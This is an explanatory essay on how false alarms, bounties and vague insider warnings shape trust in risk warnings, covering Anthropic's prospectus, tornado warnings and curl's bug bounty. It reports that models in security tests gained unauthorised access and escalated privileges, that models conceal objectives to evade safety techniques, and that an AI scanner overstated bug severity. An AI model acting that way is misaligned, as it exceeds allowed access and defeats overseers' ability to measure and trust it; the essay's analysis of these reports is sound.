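In 2025, 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023, according to the Conference Board, a business research group. Anthropic described its risks at much greater length in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its flotation in November. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. They fill 93 of 335 pages, while SpaceX's filled 38 of more than 250, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

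Anthropic's prospectus warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The warning would be just as true if that probability were one in a million. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing mentions this risk only briefly and plays it down.

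Other passages are much more informative. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and reached someone's personal information. The filing also explains that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Investors can see from this which way that ability could change and why, though the word "may" protects the company whatever happens. They have to find these passages in more than 90 pages, which cover subjects ranging from staff turnover to the end of humanity.

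### Whether false alarms stop people listening

Safe warnings would do little harm if readers skipped them and still noticed the next real one. The best evidence on whether they do comes from tornado warnings. In 2008, about three quarters of those issued by the US National Weather Service were false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the country with different false alarm ratios (the share of tornado warnings that are false alarms). They tried to hold everything else constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more. Longer notice prevented about as many deaths as false alarms caused. They concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties just by accepting more false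 alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

Tornado forecasters raised their threshold for issuing a warning, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. As a result, they issued fewer false alarms, but they also missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover.

Later findings on how people respond are less clear. Residents disagree about what counts as a false alarm, and their impression of how often warnings fail doesn't match their county's record. That makes it harder to explain how the record could affect their behaviour, although some researchers have found that it does. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a 2019 survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto found that a county's false alarm ratio didn't predict whether its residents took shelter.

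Some critics say that people who warn of AI catastrophe are crying wolf. The journalist Kevin Roose said at a conference in December 2024 that AI safety advocates had this problem, because companies kept releasing systems and no catastrophe followed. Defenders reply that critics rarely cite a prediction that failed. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his prediction can't be proved wrong before 2043. When OpenAI delayed its GPT-2 model in 2019, it was worried about misinformation and similar misuse rather than catastrophe. Defenders also point out that a call for regulation isn't a forecast of disaster. A government can sensibly guard against a 5% risk even though the disaster probably won't happen.

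The defenders seem to be right that few predictions have failed, but this is partly because few gave a date. Some advocates also lost credibility by proposing strict rules for models above a certain size after developers had released larger ones without disaster.

If advocates gave a probability of catastrophe for each release, their warnings could be judged against what happened. An advocate who gave each of ten major releases a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would have had a 90% chance of seeing none, so the absence of one is only weak evidence against her estimates. Someone who had said 20% each time would have had only an 11% chance of seeing none, and should now reconsider those estimates.

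### Paying for each finding

A *bug bounty* pays outsiders who report security flaws in software. It usually rewards correct reports and charges nothing for false alarms, which worked when reports took real effort to write.

The curl project, which maintains a free program for transferring data, started a bug bounty in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Then AI let people produce reports with almost no effort. The share that curl confirmed fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025, according to its founder, Daniel Stenberg, whose blog posts on the subject include *The pressure* (2026). If checking a report takes an hour, maintainers went from spending less than 7 hours for each real flaw to spending more than 20. If the reward were $500, a 5% chance of getting it would be worth $25 to a reporter, so even a report she thinks is probably wrong would be worth sending.

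LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes several remedies Stenberg tried. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, and they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

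Reports fell sharply at first. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that false ones had almost vanished by spring. Accurate ones, however, were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, although curl no longer paid for them. Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026 describes a period with about ten reports a day. Better AI models probably explain most of the improvement, so we can't tell from curl's experience how much ending the bounty achieved. Bounties can't fully explain the original flood of reports, since Ruby, Node and Rails also paid them and saw no real increase.

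Exaggeration continued without the money. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that curl had joined voluntarily, sent the project 45 "security vulnerabilities". The results are in Stenberg (2026), *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| Curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report suggested a fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg still considered the reports high-quality, but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Curl had also recently raised its own standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The scanner's makers may have had the same incentive as the supplier of the email assistant, because missing a real vulnerability would embarrass them far more than mislabelling a bug.

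Human reporters exaggerate too. Stenberg writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that it is "basically unheard of" for a reporter to understate a problem. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low and medium-severity flaws in public, so that others can help assess them.

Larger organisations have also changed their rules. GitHub split its bug bounty into public and private schemes in July, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. In August, Apple limited how many open reports each person can have, which raised concerns about delays to credible reports, as Ticong (2026) describes in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*. Google stopped accepting product reports in its open-source scheme, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source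 bug bounty*.

### What each reward makes a reporter do

A refundable deposit makes reporters think before sending a report. Suppose a confirmed flaw earns $500 and a wrong report forfeits a deposit of $125. A reporter then gains on average only if she is more than 20% sure the flaw will be confirmed, because 125 ÷ (500 + 125) is 0.2.

That deposit could stop people from sending warnings the project needs. Suppose a check costs $200 and an undiscovered flaw costs users $20,000, so a suspicion is worth checking if it has more than about a 1% chance of being right. If reporters have 100 suspicions, each with a 10% chance of being right, the deposit stops them from sending any. The project saves $20,000 in checks and $5,000 in rewards, but its users lose $200,000 to the ten real flaws. With a deposit of about $5, reporters would send suspicions that had as little as a 1% chance of being right.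 Stenberg has rejected charging people, partly because international payments and refunds are a burden and partly because a fee would deter some who have found real problems.

Penalties inside a company can have the same effect. If an employee expects a false alarm to hurt her career nine times as much as a correct warning would help it, she has reason to stay silent unless she is more than 90% sure she is right.

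With a proper score, reporters give a probability instead. Suppose the base rate of confirmation is 5%, and the project pays for each bit gained over it. A reporter who says 60% gains 3.6 bits if the project confirms the flaw and loses 1.2 if it doesn't. Someone who says 5% for every report earns nothing, and someone who says 90% for every report loses 2.9 bits per report on average, because only 5% are confirmed.

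This scheme has two weaknesses. Reporters can escape their losses by opening a new account, unless they have put down a deposit or have a reputation to protect. They can also submit 1,000 worthless reports and give each one a 0.1% chance of being real. If none turns out to be real, they earn about 73 bits, about as much as for twenty confirmed flaws to which they gave a 60% chance. To prevent this, whoever runs the scheme should choose the cases, for example by asking every tester for probabilities on the same 50 deployments.

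Bounties for AI flaws have often paid for severity and novelty. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first "universal" jailbreak, a single prompt that could get its ChatGPT agent to answer all ten questions in a biological and chemical safety test. Requiring all ten answers encourages reporters to look for serious weaknesses instead of lucky replies. Paying only the first finder avoids paying twice for one flaw, but it makes people hurry and gives later finders little reason to come forward. If twenty people found the same jailbreak within a week, the developer would want to know, because attackers could probably find it too. It could pay a small amount for independent rediscoveries, though friends might share a jailbreak and all claim to have found it.

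Reputation systems encourage reporters to protect their standing, but a newcomer with a serious finding may have to wait behind better-known reporters. Limits on submissions make people choose their best work. Curl, for example, now allows each contributor only two open proposals for code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. But a similar limit on reports would delay warnings from someone who finds ten serious flaws in a week.

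Rewards could also depend on whether a finding changes a decision, such as delaying a release or turning off a feature. Testers would then have a reason to look for faults that affect users and to show how to reproduce them. Paying for every fix would be too generous. Of the scanner's 45 reports on curl, 41 identified real problems, but most were problems no user had ever run into. A larger difficulty is that the developer makes the decision and could avoid paying by ignoring the finding. The developer would have to state beforehand which results would delay a release, and let an outsider judge whether a tester had produced one. It should also reward evidence that a costly precaution is unnecessary, or testers will look only for faults.

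### Vague alarms from insiders

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within two days.

Forlini (2026) criticised Coxon's warning as vague in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Coxon named no project to stop and no leader who should resign, proposed no law, and gave no example of managers ignoring a danger. The journalist Taylor Lorenz predicted that such generalities would lead to "terrible policy". Another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, pointed out that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company's practices.

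As a forecast, "could kill us all" is a safe warning. But Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe can be checked, and Anthropic's head of alignment quickly supported it, putting the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%.

Insiders may also have good reasons for leaving out details. Confidentiality agreements can forbid them to describe projects or quote internal messages. In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that ordinary whistleblower protections don't go far enough, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. If the public listened only to insiders who brought documents, it would hear only from those willing to risk a lawsuit, if anyone. Forlini disagrees with critics who think Coxon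 did more harm than good, and suggests that Coxon's lack of detail may make it easier for other researchers to speak.

A vague warning can still be evidence if insiders seldom give one without cause. Suppose one in 200 departing researchers would issue such a warning at a careful company, and one in 40 at a reckless one. The warning then has a likelihood ratio of 5, and a reader who thought there was a 20% chance the company was reckless should raise that to 56%. Coxon reportedly gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, which strengthens the evidence because someone who wasn't worried would be less likely to do that. If such warnings became common among people leaving any AI company, the ratio would fall towards 1.

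A regulator can't tell which decision was reckless even from a ratio of 5. But that ratio can justify an inquiry, which costs much less than halting a company's work. Investigators with access to documents can then look for the details that the insider couldn't publish.

Insiders can often be more precise without revealing secrets. They can state a probability, say whether the problem lies in testing, security or the pace of releases, and name something outsiders should expect to see by a certain date. Where the law allows, they can also give a regulator a full account and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it. This is a short code that would later prove they hadn't changed the text. They would need to say how many accounts they had filed, because someone who filed fifty different predictions could later reveal only the one that came true.
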